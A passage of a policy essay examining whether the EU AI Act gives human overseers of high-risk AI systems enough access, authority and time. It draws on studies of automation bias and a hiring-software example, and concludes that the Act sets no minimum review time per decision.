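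In a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg noted that the Act contains few specifications for technical design. The provider has to work out oversight measures that are proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It can build them into the system or leave them to the organisation that uses it. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign competent people with authority and to support them.

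Hallsworth complains that the Act doesn't address whether supervisors will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job, or how long they could keep it up. He is mistaken about skills, which Article 26 addresses. He has a better case on attention and endurance, because the Act doesn't limit how long a person may supervise without a break or how many systems she may supervise at once.

### Does the law provide time, access and authority?

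The conditions for effective oversight that Langer and colleagues describe offer a way to compare the law with the evidence.

| Condition | What the evidence calls for | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the relevant facts | Visible data sources and an independent way to check results | A duty to make monitoring and interpretation possible, with few details about how |
| Power to change the outcome | Enough time to act before harm is done | Authority and the ability to override or stop the system, but no minimum time |
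| Self-control | Breaks, a manageable load and experience of failures | Training and support, but no limits on load |
| Intentions that fit the role | A reason to care about losses that fall on others | A duty to assign the role, which cannot ensure motivation |

The Act is strongest on authority. Its provisions on access are so general that they could allow a display that explains a decision without giving the supervisor anything to check it against. In another working group, on software that matches applicants to jobs, participants distinguished between reviewing individual matches and monitoring the system's overall performance. Someone who sees one application at a time might judge each rejection reasonable and never discover that the system rejects older applicants more often.

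The duty to make people aware of automation bias may also achieve less than lawmakers hoped. Everyone in the spacecraft experiment knew that the aid could fail, but most of those who had only received a warning still missed its first failure. Given this evidence, providers should let supervisors practise with failures instead of describing the bias in a manual.

Langer and Sarah Sterz argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. On this view, an employer can't make someone responsible just by giving her the title of overseer. If she can't see what went wrong or can't act in time, the employer has little reason to blame her.

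The largest gap in the Act concerns time. Suppose an employer asks one trained recruiter to oversee software that screens 1,000 applications a day. She has full authority to overrule it, but in an eight-hour day she has about 29 seconds for each application. A regulator could object that such oversight is out of proportion to the risk, but the Act sets no minimum time per application.
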